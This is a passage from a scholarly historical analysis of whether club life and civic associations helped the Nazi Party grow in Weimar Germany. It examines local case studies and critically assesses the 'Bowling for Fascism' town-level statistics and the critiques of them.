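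In a rural district of Bavaria, Zdenek Zofka found that local opinion leaders mattered most. Satyanath and colleagues describe how the Nazis in one small town won over two such men from the Catholic Bavarian People's Party in 1931 and 1932. Both were active in the fire brigade, the gymnastics association and the theater club, and their conversion gave the local Nazi branch a major boost. In other places, too, the Nazis won villages by recruiting people their neighbors listened to.

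Fire brigades made respected farmers and innkeepers more visible and more trusted, but these men might have persuaded their neighbors to support the Nazis even in a village with no clubs. Zofka's evidence is therefore stronger on the importance of respected individuals than on the importance of the number of associations. It also shows that ties to a Catholic party did not always keep a man from supporting the Nazis.

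### The party's lone members

The sociologist Helmut Anheier (2001), in *Movement Development and Organizational Networks*, studied people who joined the Nazi Party although their town had no local branch. The party called them single members and administered them directly from Munich. Its registry listed 652 between 1925 and 1930. They never made up more than about 1 percent of the party, but some went on to found the first branch in their town. Anheier used the party's surviving personnel files to find out which other organizations each person belonged to and whether they had founded a branch, then compared the two.

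| Other organizations on record | Single members | Share who founded a branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 2% |
| One | 81 | 12% |
| Two | 40 | 22% |
| Three | 23 | 13% |
| Four or more | 32 | 37% |

Single members with four or more ties were about 18 times as likely to found a branch as those with none, and about three times as likely as those with one. The first ratio is imprecise because it compares roughly 12 founders among 32 people with roughly 10 among 475, so a few more memberships in the lost records could change it a good deal. Anheier thinks many memberships are missing from the files. Fewer may be missing for founders, who probably left thicker files than men who had only paid their dues.

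Later readers have also misread the ratio. Satyanath and colleagues describe these ties as civic, but 350 of the 397 memberships that Anheier found were in right-wing nationalist groups. Many of these groups were paramilitary units or their successors, and others were antisemitic leagues. At least two, the Völkischer Block and the Grossdeutsche Volksgemeinschaft, had served as cover organizations while the Nazi Party was illegal, so their members had in effect been Nazis already. Only the other 47 memberships were in groups such as sports clubs, the Red Cross, walking clubs and volunteer fire brigades.

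Alfred D., an architect from Franconia, had a career typical of the more active founders. He served in the First World War, fought with a right-wing militia in several uprisings, joined the Nazi Party in 1923 and took part in Hitler's attempted coup. While the party was banned, he founded branches of one of its cover organizations. In 1926 he moved to the town of Auerbach to open a practice and start a Nazi branch, but residents opposed to the party organized against him. They called for a boycott of his business and soon drove him out. Two years later he helped to found the branch in Lauf.

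Anheier concludes from such cases that the theory of mass society is wrong about the founders, because they were not isolated people. But their ties formed what he calls concentric circles rather than cross-cutting ones, and they had only sporadic links to the rest of German civil society. Their social position may also explain part of the pattern. Among single members with a known occupation, 14 percent came from the upper middle or upper class, compared with 5 percent of all party members. Such people had more money and better connections, which would have helped them join organizations and start a branch.

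The founders were a small group, but Anheier estimates that they may have created nearly a quarter of the 771 branches the party added between the end of 1925 and the end of 1928. He cautions that this figure includes many people whose role he could only infer, and that the party's statistics did not record closures and mergers.

Voting figures suggest that the nationalist camp also mattered to the party's later success. In the presidential election of 1925, parties and leagues hostile to the republic, including the Stahlhelm, rallied behind Paul von Hindenburg. The political scientist Jürgen Falter, whom Anheier cites, found a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, between Hindenburg's results across electoral districts and the Nazis' results between 1930 and 1933. Part of this correlation probably reflects voters who had disliked the republic all along, regardless of which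 groups they belonged to.

### The farmers' league

The Nazis' capture of the Reichslandbund is the clearest case of takeover from within. Farmers had at first shown little interest in Hitler. In 1928 the Nazis did worse in the mainly rural districts of East Prussia, Pomerania and East Hanover than in the country as a whole. Berman explains that most small farmers had already left the liberal and conservative parties and either withdrawn from national politics or turned to splinter parties. When the Depression came, large landowners used their influence on the conservatives to obtain subsidies, while small farmers had no comparable advocate.

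The party's agricultural staff exploited this gap, following the instruction sheet of November 1930 and Darré's plan to capture the league from within. Once the Nazis controlled the league, they could use its newspapers and meetings to spread the party's message to members who might never have gone to a Nazi rally.

The capture cannot have started the party's rise in the countryside, because the Nazis had already won more than 20 percent of the vote in East Prussia, Pomerania and East Hanover in September 1930, two months before the instruction sheet. Darré's campaign may have helped them raise that share to nearly half by July 1932, but two more years of falling farm incomes may also have contributed.

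The league is also the best example of a direct link between an association and the end of the republic. In January 1933 Chancellor Kurt von Schleicher lost Hindenburg's confidence, and Hitler soon replaced him. Berman, following the political scientist Bernt Hagtvet, attributes Schleicher's fall partly to the league's efforts against him, which the Nazis were by then directing. Hindenburg was a landowner and listened to agricultural leaders. This influence came from a few officers of one national organization who had access to the president, so the case is weak evidence about the political effect of thousands of local clubs.

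### Catholics and socialists

The Nazis did worst among Catholics and socialist workers, many of whom belonged to dense networks of associations tied to their own parties. The German Bundestag's table of election results shows that the main political camps fared differently as the Nazis rose.

| Share of the national vote | May 1928 | July 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic parties (Centre and Bavarian People's Party) | 15.2% | 15.7% |
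| Social Democrats and Communists together | 40.4% | 35.9% |
| The two main liberal parties | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| German National People's Party (conservative) | 14.2% | 5.9% |
| Nazi Party | 2.6% | 37.4% |

The Catholic parties held their share and the workers' parties lost about a ninth of theirs, while the liberals almost disappeared. Differences between regions were just as large. In July 1932 the Nazis won about 20 percent in the mostly Catholic district of Cologne-Aachen and 51 percent in Protestant Schleswig-Holstein. These figures cannot show how individuals voted. The Social Democrats lost many votes in these years, while the Communists, who were also enemies of the republic, gained votes.

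In Schwäbisch Hall, a town in Württemberg, the three parties that had founded the republic together won more than 80 percent of the vote in January 1919 and just under 35 percent in March 1933. Schnabel, in *Auf dem Weg ins Dritte Reich*, points out that they had lost most of their supporters before the Nazis began to rise, though by 1928 the Centre had lost far fewer than the Social Democrats or the liberal Democrats. This agrees with Berman's view that the older parties were losing voters while the Nazis were still a fringe group.

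Berman argues that Catholics and socialists resisted Nazism largely because their parties were closely tied to their clubs. A Social Democrat could read the party's newspaper, sing in its choir and exercise in its gymnastics club, so he had less need of a new movement and rarely met its recruiters. The liberal parties offered their voters nothing comparable.

There are other explanations, however. Satyanath and colleagues note that Catholics had distrusted the nationalist right since Bismarck's campaign against their church, and that angry workers could vote Communist instead. Germany's Catholic bishops also took a stand against the Nazis after the 1930 election. Catholics did not necessarily have more clubs than Protestants, either. The church itself organized much of their social life, and mostly Catholic towns tended to have fewer independent associations for their size. The loyalty that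 church and party had built up over decades, which clubs helped sustain, may have made these voters less likely to support the Nazis.

This protection also had limits. In Villingen, a town in the Black Forest, the Centre led the Nazis by 15 percentage points in November 1932. Four months later, with Hitler in office, each party had about 37 percent.

The Catholic and socialist cases also expose a weakness in Berman's argument. Close ties between parties and clubs could explain both these voters' resistance and the republic's collapse, since the same ties divided German society. Berman needs to specify which effect was larger, and the vote figures measure only the resistance.

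### The Reichsbanner

Defenders of the republic built a mass association of their own. In February 1924, members of the Social Democrats, the Centre and the liberal Democrats founded the Reichsbanner Schwarz-Rot-Gold, a veterans' league named after the republic's black, red and gold flag. It marched on national holidays and guarded the meetings of republican parties. The league claimed about three million members. Historians put the real number much lower, but even a million would have made it larger than the Stahlhelm.

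The Reichsbanner was meant to be a bridging association of workers, Catholics and the liberal middle class, but the great majority of its members were Social Democrats. It therefore mobilized people who already supported the republic, and it had little access to the Protestant shopkeepers, farmers and clerks who were moving to the Nazis. Most of the men who might have spoken against Hitler in Emil Wissner's gymnastics clubs belonged to other clubs.

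It also depended on political leaders determined to stay within the law. On July 20, 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to remove Prussia's Social Democratic-led government, which controlled the largest police force in Germany. The party's leaders did not call on the Reichsbanner or the trade unions to resist. They expected the army to win any fight, and they thought a general strike was hopeless with about six million people out of work. Instead, they appealed to the courts and prepared for the next election. According to Allen, Reichsbanner men in Northeim had plans to mobilize at short notice in 1933 and waited for an order that never came. The new government banned the organization that spring.

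The Reichsbanner's failure is hard to blame on a lack of members or discipline. Its opponents held the chancellor's office and could count on the army, and the Communists, who had their own fighting league, treated the Social Democrats as enemies. Nobody can know whether the Reichsbanner would have succeeded if its leaders had given the order in July 1932. A large association could protect a crowd or a meeting hall, but deciding for itself when to defend the constitution by force would have meant breaking with the parties it served.

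### Decaying clubs and other objections

Berman and Koshar describe the Nazis as moving into a lively world of clubs. Oded Heilbronner and Matthias Schmidt argued instead that middle-class associations in the Black Forest, in south-west Germany, were decaying after 1930, and that this decay gave the Nazis their opportunity. Their 1993 article is titled *Der verlassene Stammtisch*, "the deserted regulars' table", after the table in a German inn where the same people meet every week. Heilbronner's later book (1998) has a chapter on the disintegration of social life in the region between 1929 and 1932.

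Middle-class clubs had never been strong in the poorer rural parts of southern Baden, and the economic crisis brought many of them almost to a standstill. The middle-class parties there stopped functioning at about the same time, and the Nazis made their great gains in 1932. This sequence fits the theory of mass society better than any of the evidence from Marburg. But the Depression could have weakened the clubs and increased the Nazi vote separately, since people who lose their income may both stop paying club dues and turn against the government.

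The two accounts may describe different places and different stages of the party's growth. Marburg was a university town full of organizations, and much of Koshar's evidence concerns people who joined the party and worked for it. Heilbronner and Schmidt wrote about a countryside with few organizations, at a time when the Nazis were already a national force and reached people through newspapers and rallies. A party may need clubs to find its first activists when it is small, but once it is famous it can win votes where club life has collapsed. If so, neither a high nor a low number of clubs would have kept the Nazis out.

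Reiter thinks Berman misread Weimar's associations. He also argues that she and the political scientist Ariel Armony rely too much on the state to explain whether civil society helps democracy. He thinks they focus on the state because scholars have lacked a theory for judging the democratic potential of civil society itself.

Anheier's figures lend some support to this objection. If most of the founders' ties were to militias and antisemitic leagues, the character of those groups matters, and treating them as part of a politically neutral network would hide it. Wissner's gymnasts and the Bavarian fire brigade support Berman's argument better, because neither group's purpose favored Hitler. Reiter's objection also applies less to Berman's 2021 essay, which pays much more attention to the divisions between associations.

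### The clubs under Nazi rule

After January 1933 the Nazis brought associations under their control, which they called *Gleichschaltung*, or coordination. They banned socialist and Communist organizations, seized their property and arrested many of their leaders. Other clubs usually survived if they accepted a reliable chairman, gave up internal elections and expelled their Jewish members. Some did so before anyone forced them to. The German gymnasts' association adopted a rule excluding Jews in April 1933. The Stahlhelm in effect became part of the SA and fully merged with it in 1935.

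Even clubs with no political interest could end up serving the regime. According to Zeitgeschichte-online, Germany's associations of dog breeders and trainers came under the authority of the army, and around the end of 1941 control passed to the SS, which ran the concentration camps. At about the same time, the camps began to use dogs systematically so that guards could leave for the front.

Open resistance by ordinary clubs was rare. Some workers' clubs dissolved themselves rather than accept Nazi leaders, and some of their members kept meeting privately. Catholic associations held out longer because Hitler's government had promised to protect them in a treaty with the Vatican in July 1933. It broke the promise step by step and had banned the main Catholic youth organizations by the end of the decade. In Northeim, Allen found that many people stopped going to their clubs because they took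 little pleasure in an evening with friends when they had to watch every word. He called the result the atomization of society. In his account, the isolation that Arendt thought had prepared the way for dictatorship came largely after the Nazis took power.

Berman argues that the Nazis could take over so quickly because they were already inside many organizations. That is plausible for the farmers' league, but fear of the police and the SA may be enough to explain the takeover of a choir or a chess club. A historian could test her claim by comparing how soon clubs with and without Nazi members before 1933 came under Nazi control. If both kinds did so within the same few months, earlier infiltration would have made little difference.

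### What local evidence can establish

Local histories are best at showing how recruitment worked, in detail that statistics on clubs and party members cannot supply. They can establish that Wissner was a gymnast long before he became a Nazi, that party leaders told branches to use personal contacts, and that two Bavarian fire brigade members brought others with them.

It is much harder to tell how typical these cases were. Historians have studied Marburg and Northeim partly because the Nazis did so well there. Heilbronn, an industrial town with strong Social Democratic and liberal parties, is less famous. Four men founded a Nazi branch there as early as July 1922, but it stayed small for a long time, and Schlösser (2003) describes the movement's position in the town before 1933 as quite difficult. A reader who knew only the famous cases would easily overestimate how often the Nazis turned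 local contacts into a mass following.

Nazi Party membership varied far more between the municipalities of a single county than between counties, according to *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, a discussion paper by Luis Bosshart and colleagues. Forty percent of municipalities had no recorded members. One well-studied town may therefore be a poor guide even to the villages around it, which is why Satyanath and colleagues collected figures on clubs and party members for 229 towns and cities.

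Local histories also cannot show what would have happened without the clubs. Wissner was a salesman, so he would have met plenty of people even if he had never gone to a gymnasium. Without associations to work through, party organizers might have put more effort into workplaces, family ties and door-to-door canvassing. The records from Marburg and Bavaria show that clubs were useful to the Nazis, but they do not establish Berman's stronger 1997 claim that the party could never have won over so many people in a weaker civil society.

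## The study of 229 German towns and cities

Evidence from Marburg shows that many Nazis belonged to clubs, but not whether the party grew faster in towns with more clubs. Satyanath and colleagues counted the clubs in 229 towns and cities and estimated how quickly people joined the party in each between 1925 and January 1933. People joined faster where there were more clubs. The difference was moderate and largest in the party's early years. It appeared for hiking and animal-breeding clubs as well as for veterans' clubs.

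### Counting clubs and party members

In the 1920s, German cities printed directories of addresses, such as those of doctors, bank branches, and local clubs. Often the only surviving copy was in the town's own library or archive, so the researchers had to contact the towns one by one. Of the 547 towns with more than 10,000 inhabitants in 1925, 65 are now in Poland or Russia, 170 did not reply, and 115 had no surviving directory. That left 197, and the researchers also found directories for 32 smaller places.

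These directories listed 22,127 associations. More than 45 percent were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeders' societies. Another 13.5 percent were military associations, mainly of veterans. The researchers left out political associations. They also left out religious ones, because they wanted to measure what people organized for themselves rather than what the church provided. Their figures therefore cover little of the Catholic social life that may have kept some people away from the Nazis.

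The average town had 2.6 associations per 1,000 inhabitants, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so a town one standard deviation above the average had about 4.2. William Sheridan Allen found far more in Northeim, one of the 229 towns, where he counted about 16 clubs per 1,000 inhabitants. Northeim may have been unusual, but the directories probably also missed many small clubs. If some publishers were more thorough than others, part of the difference in density between towns comes from how completely the directories listed clubs, not from how many clubs existed.

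The number of clubs is also only a rough guide to the number of members. In the 42 cities where Satyanath and colleagues could compare the two, the correlation between sports clubs per head and sports club members per head was 0.47.

The data on party members come from a sample that Jürgen Falter and the sociologist William Brustein drew from the Nazi Party's surviving card index. It includes 9,169 people who joined in one of these towns by January 1933, roughly 2 percent of all who did. In the selected boxes, Falter and Brustein took every card they came to for people who had joined before 1930, but only the first few cards for 1930 to 1932. As a result, their sample has about the same number of recruits in each of those three years, although a more representative sample shows recruitment rising two and a half times.

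Satyanath and colleagues solved the sampling problem by comparing towns within each year and then averaging the years. But this gives a year such as 1927 as much weight as 1932, when far more people joined the Nazi Party.

The towns were similar to Germany as a whole in religion and occupation, and the Nazis won 40 percent of the vote there in March 1933, compared with about 44 percent nationally. But the towns averaged 72,000 inhabitants, and the study includes no villages, so it cannot show whether clubs helped the party among farmers, who were some of its most important supporters by 1932.

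### How much faster the party grew

The simplest comparison divides the towns into two halves by association density. About 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined the party in the denser half and about 28 in the other, a difference of 27 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Bowling for Adolf* (Voth, Voigtländer and Satyanath 2013), covered just over 100 towns and found almost twice as much party entry in the densest third as in the least dense third. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the outer thirds differ more in density than the two halves do.

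Either comparison could mislead because towns with many clubs also differed in other ways that affected support for the Nazis. Large cities and towns with many blue-collar workers had fewer clubs per head, and Catholics relied more on the church for their social life. The researchers therefore used regression, which estimates how two quantities vary together among towns that are alike in other measured respects. Their baseline regression accounted for population, the share of Catholics and the share of blue-collar workers.

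In this calculation, a town with one standard deviation more associations per head had, on average, a party entry rate 0.25 standard deviations higher. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong link. In the uncorrected membership sample, which gives the same 0.25, this amounts to nearly a fifth of the average town's entry rate. But association density alone accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in entry between towns, so it is a poor predictor of any one town's entry rate.

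The estimated link fell from 0.25 to 0.14 SD when the researchers weighted the sample to match the party's real growth, so that the many recruits of 1931 and 1932 counted fully. It also fell to 0.14 SD when they compared towns only with others in the same state and controlled for more economic and political differences. They regard this second figure as a cautious estimate, because part of the historical variation in club life came from differences between states.

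Another version of the calculation relates the logarithm of the number of party entrants to the logarithm of the number of clubs. The coefficient, called an elasticity, is 0.156. Among towns of the same size, 1 percent more clubs went with about 0.156 percent more entrants, and twice as many clubs went with about 11 percent more.

Doubling the number of clubs went with about 11 percent more entry, not the 15.6 percent that Satyanath and colleagues report. The correct multiplier is 2 to the power 0.156, or 1.114. An average city of 70,000 people had around 2,000 entrants, so a doubling would go with about 230 more, not the 312 they calculate. Their summary figure of at least 15 percent for a one-SD increase is correct. One SD of the logarithm is 0.942, or about 2.6 times as many clubs, and 2.6 to the power 0.156 gives an increase of about 16 percent.

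### How existing members recruited others

To test whether each party member brought in more people where clubs were common, the researchers followed membership in each town from year to year and estimated the following equation, where *i* is a town and *t* a year:

growth(i,t) = β × ln M(i,t−1) × A(i) + γ × ln M(i,t−1) + η(i) + δ(t) + ε(i,t)

- growth(i,t) is the growth of the party's membership in the town that year, measured in logarithms.
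- M(i,t−1) is the number of members a year earlier, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- A(i) is association density, which the researchers could measure only once for each town.
- γ is the relationship between existing membership and later growth in an imaginary town with no clubs.
- β is the change in that relationship with each additional club per 1,000 inhabitants. It should be positive if clubs helped members to recruit.
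- η(i) is a constant for each town. It absorbs everything about the town that stayed the same, such as its religion or a long nationalist tradition.
- δ(t) is a constant for each year, which absorbs national events such as the Depression.
- ε(i,t) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The town constant also absorbs any direct effect of density, so the equation can test whether existing party members had a larger effect on growth in towns with many clubs, but not whether the party grew faster there overall.

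For 1925 to 1932, the estimates were −0.611 for γ and 0.0355 for β. The negative γ means that the party's percentage growth slowed as it became larger, as one would expect once the easiest recruits had joined. The positive β means that growth slowed less in towns with more clubs per inhabitant. In a town with 2 clubs per 1,000 inhabitants, having twice as many members was associated with logarithmic growth about 0.37 lower the next year, compared with about 0.33 lower in a town with 4 clubs per 1,000.

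This advantage was much larger at the beginning. From 1925 to 1928, in a town with average party membership, one standard deviation more density went with about 18 percentage points more growth a year (average growth was 34 percent). From 1929 to 1932, the difference was 5 to 6 points (average growth was 63 percent). The early estimate is not very secure, because the sample contains only about 12 recruits per town for those four years.

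A simpler comparison gives similar results. The link between club density and party entry was 0.26 standard deviations in 1925–28 and 0.15 from 1929 on. With more controls, the gap was about the same, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 times in 100 if density mattered equally in both periods. Towns where many people joined early also had more recruits later, and the researchers estimate that about 40 percent of the link between clubs and later entry ran through these early members.

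The timing fits the idea that clubs helped the party by bringing people into contact with its members when it had few. It does not show what happened when they met. The economic historians Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, criticize the study for having no model of how recruitment worked. They set out a simple one in the article's online appendix (2024). In it, a recruiter belongs to a fraction *p* of a town's clubs, knows the influential gossips in each, and wins *k* new members per club through them. If the town has *N* clubs per resident, he wins *kpN* recruits per resident, so recruitment rises with the density of clubs.

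But recruitment would also rise with club density if recruiters merely knew what sort of people joined which clubs and approached the most promising ones. In that case, trust between members would have contributed nothing. The town statistics fit both explanations, so the stories of Emil Wissner and the Bavarian fire brigade members are better evidence that trust mattered.

### From members to votes

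The Nazis also won more votes in towns with more clubs. This finding covers only three elections, because town-level results were not available for the two in 1932.

| Election | Average Nazi share in these towns | Extra share with one SD more density | Part attributed to party entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 3.4% | 0.9 points | 86% |
| September 1930 | 18.4% | 1.4 points | 79% |
| March 1933 | 40.0% | 1.4 points | 46% |

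In 1928 the extra vote share linked to denser club life was about a quarter of the Nazi Party's average vote, but the party was still tiny. By 1933 the extra share was less than 4 percent of the party's average vote. Clubs may have helped the Nazis get started, but even if the whole link was causal, differences in club life explain very little of the 40 percent they eventually won.

The last column comes from a mediation test, which estimates how much of a link runs through an intermediate step, in this case party entry. In 1928, each additional club per 1,000 inhabitants was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.56 percentage points higher. Among towns with the same rate of party entry, the figure was 0.08 points. The test attributes the difference, 86 percent of the original link, to party entry. This makes sense for 1928, when the party got little attention in national politics and depended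 on its members to campaign, whereas by 1933 voters had many other ways of hearing about Hitler.

The division is valid only under the strong assumption that nothing outside the calculation raised both party membership and the Nazi vote. A town whose people already hated the republic would probably have supplied both more members and more voters, and votes that came from this hatred would then be attributed to the members' influence. Votes could also have raised membership, since the party's success in 1930 attracted new members, whom the researchers count when they explain the 1933 vote.

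With more controls and comparisons only within states, the share of the link between clubs and votes attributed to party entry was 90 percent for 1928 but 36 percent for 1933. The link itself was also weaker and remained statistically significant only for 1928. The study provides better evidence that clubs were associated with party membership than with votes.

### Chess clubs and veterans

Voth and colleagues considered whether clubs were linked to Nazi Party membership simply because they were full of militaristic men who wanted revenge on France and would have liked the Nazis anyway. If so, veterans' associations should predict party entry and hobby clubs should not.

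To check whether the link came only from veterans, the researchers defined a group of civic clubs that included hikers, chess players, musicians, women's clubs and animal breeders. They left out gymnastics clubs, sports clubs and choirs, some of which had become more nationalist between the wars. Towns with one standard deviation (SD) more civic clubs had, on average, 0.24 SD more party entry, and those with one SD more military associations had 0.29 SD more. Because towns with many clubs of one kind usually had many of the other, the researchers also analyzed both together. The link for civic clubs was then 0.21 SD and still statistically significant, while the link for military associations fell to 0.11 SD and was no longer significant. The Nazis' advantage in towns with many clubs therefore did not come only from veterans.

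The study divided the clubs into Putnam's two types, bridging and bonding. Based on its published list, about 16,300 of the 22,127 associations count as bridging and about 4,300 as bonding. It left out the rest because they could arguably fit either type.

| | Bridging | Bonding |
|---|---|---|
| **Clubs included** | Sports, gymnastics, choirs, music, chess, hiking, animal breeding, local heritage, citizens' and other hobby clubs | Veterans' associations, student fraternities, lodges, gentlemen's clubs |
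| **Share of all clubs** | 74% | 19% |
| **Link with party entry** | 0.17 SD | 0.29 SD |

The links for bridging and bonding clubs were both statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly from each other. If the two links were equally strong, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 19 times in 100. The ranking also depends on the method. When the researchers analyzed both types together and compared towns within the same state, the link was 0.15 standard deviations for bridging clubs and close to zero for bonding clubs.

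These results count strongly against the claim that bridging groups are safe, because party entry was higher where there were more of them. Putnam could still hold the weaker view that bonding groups are more dangerous, since each additional bonding club per 1,000 inhabitants was associated with about five times as much extra entry as each additional bridging club. This difference isn't visible in the standard-deviation figures because bonding clubs were much rarer.

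The researchers sorted clubs by activity because the directories did not list members, and only membership lists could show which clubs brought different social groups together. They counted every gymnastics club as bridging, although in towns such as Northeim workers and middle-class people often exercised separately. They counted veterans' associations as bonding, although the Stahlhelm brought together men of different classes. Veterans' associations also make up nearly three quarters of the bonding group, so we can learn little from the result for that group about fraternities or lodges.

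Workers' clubs are the most likely exception to the general pattern. The researchers identified them by their names, such as a workers' cycling club or a miners' bowling association. One SD more of these clubs was associated with only 0.07 SD more Nazi Party entry, which was not significant. Many workers' clubs had close ties to parties hostile to the Nazis, so this fits Berman's view that such ties protected people. But the evidence is weak, because when the researchers included workers' clubs and all other clubs together, the associations were 0.11 and 0.28 SD respectively, and the difference between them was not significant. The researchers would also have missed any workers' club whose name did not mention workers.

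There was no sign of a similar exception for Catholics, as the link between clubs and party entry was about as strong in the 70 mainly Catholic towns as in the others. The count leaves out religious associations, so the result suggests only that non-church clubs in Catholic towns offered no special protection, while the church's own groups may have offered some.

### Other parties

Comparing the parties' membership records would be the best way to test whether clubs helped every party equally, but the researchers could find no suitable records for the Nazis' rivals, so they used votes instead.

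The Communists did slightly worse in places with more clubs in all three elections, although the 1928 difference was not significant. Results for the German National People's Party (DNVP) had almost no connection with club density, even though the party shared many of the Nazis' extreme nationalist views and appealed to similar middle-class voters. Club density also had almost no connection with the average vote from 1920 to 1928 for the Social Democrats or for the German People's Party, one of the two main liberal parties.

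This counts against the idea that clubs helped all parties equally, at least in elections. It is consistent with one party using clubs better than its rivals did. The DNVP is the most useful comparison because its ideas were closest to the Nazis'. But votes are a poor measure of membership. An established party might have recruited many members through clubs and still lost votes for other reasons, as the DNVP did after 1928. We therefore do not know whether Social Democrats or conservatives also found it easier to recruit in towns with many clubs.

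### Stable and unstable states

The study's best-known qualification concerns the stability of state governments. Weimar Germany was a federation, and some of its states had much steadier governments than others. In Prussia, by far the largest, the parties that had founded the republic stayed in office from 1919 to 1932, almost always under the Social Democrat Otto Braun. Satyanath and colleagues asked whether clubs helped the Nazis less in the steadier states.

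They gave each state a stability score based on three measures for the years from 1918 to mid-1932: the share of that time its longest-serving government held office, the share its longest-serving party did, and the share the Weimar coalition of Social Democrats, the Centre and the liberal Democrats did. They combined the three using principal component analysis, which finds the single score that best captures what several measures have in common. Anhalt, Hesse and Prussia scored highest, and Württemberg lowest.

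They examined Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns, and divided the other states into a stable and an unstable group.

| Group | Towns | Link between density and party entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable states | 58 | 0.44 SD, significant |
| Stable states outside Prussia | 48 | −0.02 SD, not significant |
| Prussia | 119 | 0.14 SD, not significant |

The first two rows suggest that clubs helped the Nazis only where government was weak, though the evidence for this is considerably weaker than it looks in the table. If the pattern is real, it would support the prediction that the effect of associations depends on their political setting. It would also be encouraging for anyone who wants to rebuild associations, because a country with sound institutions could then have a lively club life without this danger.

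The first difficulty is Prussia, which had the most towns and a famously stable government and so should provide the best evidence. The link there was about half as strong as in the rest of Germany, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance. Satyanath and colleagues give its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, as 0.38 in their text and 0.429 in their table. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The p-value for the difference between the stable and unstable groups is also inconsistent, at 0.008 in the text and 0.017 in the table. That difference is significant either way, but at least one figure in each pair must be wrong or come from another version of the calculation.

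The small number of states is a more serious problem. The comparison includes more than 100 towns outside Prussia, but they belong to only 13 states, and all the towns in a state share its government. The three states that contain more than half of these towns have almost the same stability scores.

| State | Towns | Stability score | Time under Weimar coalition | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony | 21 | −1.22 | 18% | Stable |
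| Baden | 17 | −1.28 | 78% | Stable |
| Bavaria | 23 | −1.31 | 0% | Unstable |

Saxony and Baden contain 38 of the 48 towns in the stable group, and Bavaria has 23 of the 58 in the unstable group. The contrast between stable and unstable government therefore largely compares Bavaria with two states that have almost the same score.

Guinnane and Hoffman's main objection to the stability result is that it depends on how Bavaria is classified. Bavaria is the median state outside Prussia, so a researcher could put it in either group. When they moved it to the stable group and changed nothing else, the link between clubs and party entry was no longer significant in either group. They also point out that Bavaria scores low because of the third figure. The Bavarian People's Party led the state continuously for six years from 1924, but those years did not count because the party was outside the Weimar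 coalition. Without the third figure, Bavaria counts as stable and Baden as unstable, and the link is stronger in the stable states, although still not significant.

The score itself measures how stable each state was, so there is no need to divide the states into two groups. Satyanath and colleagues used the full score in an additional check, which seemed to confirm their result. In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, Guinnane and Hoffman report that this check contained an error in its margins of uncertainty. After they corrected it, clubs had a significant link with party entry only in Hesse, Lippe and Prussia, which were all stable states. The estimates for some unstable states were larger but too imprecise to rely on.

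Voigtländer and Voth (2022), two of the study's three authors, replied to an early version of this critique in *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman*. They argue that the stability result is only a secondary part of their work and that it survives proper checks. They think it is wrong to call Bavaria stable, because its history in these years was tumultuous and the Bavarian People's Party had authoritarian traditions and opposed parliamentary democracy. They also say that their critics had not questioned the main stability result, the comparison of Prussia with the rest of Germany. Guinnane and Hoffman answer that the reply did not discuss most of their points.

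Voigtländer and Voth have a good case on Bavaria's politics. Hitler attempted his coup there in 1923, and few historians would call the state a stronghold of the republic. But this is an argument about loyalty to democracy, not stability, and a government can last for years while disliking parliament. If loyalty is what matters, the researchers should have measured it directly and explained why it would make clubs harmless. Their appeal to Prussia is also weak, because they found no significant difference between Prussia and the rest in their own test.

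Even a clear difference between states would be hard to interpret, because stable governments were not randomly assigned. Satyanath and colleagues show that a state's stability did not simply follow from how many of its people voted for the Weimar coalition. Prussia was stable partly because its constitution barred parliament from dismissing a government without forming a new one. But stable states may also have differed from the others in their economies, police or the strength of their Social Democrats, and any of these could have affected how easily Nazis recruited in clubs.

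Prussia's government also regularly banned Nazi and Communist demonstrations, forbade political uniforms in public and prevented Hitler from speaking for long periods. If clubs helped the Nazis less there, the reason may have been policing rather than the public's trust in stable government. The comparison also does not test Berman's argument directly, because she was mainly concerned with whether parties had strong local organizations and close ties to their voters' clubs, and a cabinet can last for a decade without either.

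## Whether the German statistics show cause and effect

A town may have had both many clubs and many Nazi recruits because of a third factor, which economists call an omitted variable. For example, it might have had an unusually large number of shopkeepers and clerks who had lost their savings in the inflation of 1922–23. Such people were keen to found clubs, and their losses might have drawn them to the Nazis even if they had never joined a club. In that case, closing half the clubs would not have slowed the party. Satyanath and colleagues controlled for the share of blue-collar workers, but they had no measure of lost savings.

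An experimenter would solve the problem by assigning clubs to towns at random. Historians cannot do that, so the researchers tried several substitutes.

### Comparing towns that were alike

"Bowling for Fascism" first adds seven social and economic controls, such as unemployment and average income tax, and five political ones, including the number of speeches Hitler gave in the town and its past votes for four other parties. With these controls, the link between club density and party entry rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28 SD. This is mildly reassuring, because a link that remains after accounting for many measured differences is less likely to come from unmeasured ones of the same sort. But six of the seven social and economic figures date from 1933, after the Depression had changed these towns, so they may poorly describe the towns in the party's early years.

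The researchers also used all the controls to predict how many people would join the party in each town. Among towns with similar population, religion and workforce, these predictions were almost unrelated to club density. Allowing for the margin of error, measured differences between the towns could account for at most about a fifth of the main estimate.

For a more direct comparison, the researchers matched each town with above-median club density to the three most similar towns below the median. When they matched on location as well as population, religion and workforce, party entry was 0.26 SD higher in the towns with denser club life. In the strictest version, matched towns also had to be in the same state and of roughly the same size. The gap was then 0.28 SD, though a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Like added controls, matching accounts only for measured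 characteristics.

The most important check was adding state fixed effects, which limit the comparison to towns in the same state. This halved the estimate, from 0.28 SD to the cautious figure of 0.14 SD. German states had relaxed their control of clubs in different ways around 1848, and the researchers wanted to use these historical accidents, which had little to do with Nazism. But the states also had other lasting differences. In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, Guinnane and Hoffman argue that enduring regional differences in politics and religion are a more promising explanation of the results than enduring social capital. Their explanation could account for the half of the link that disappears within states, but it has more trouble accounting for the half that remains.

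### Old antisemitism

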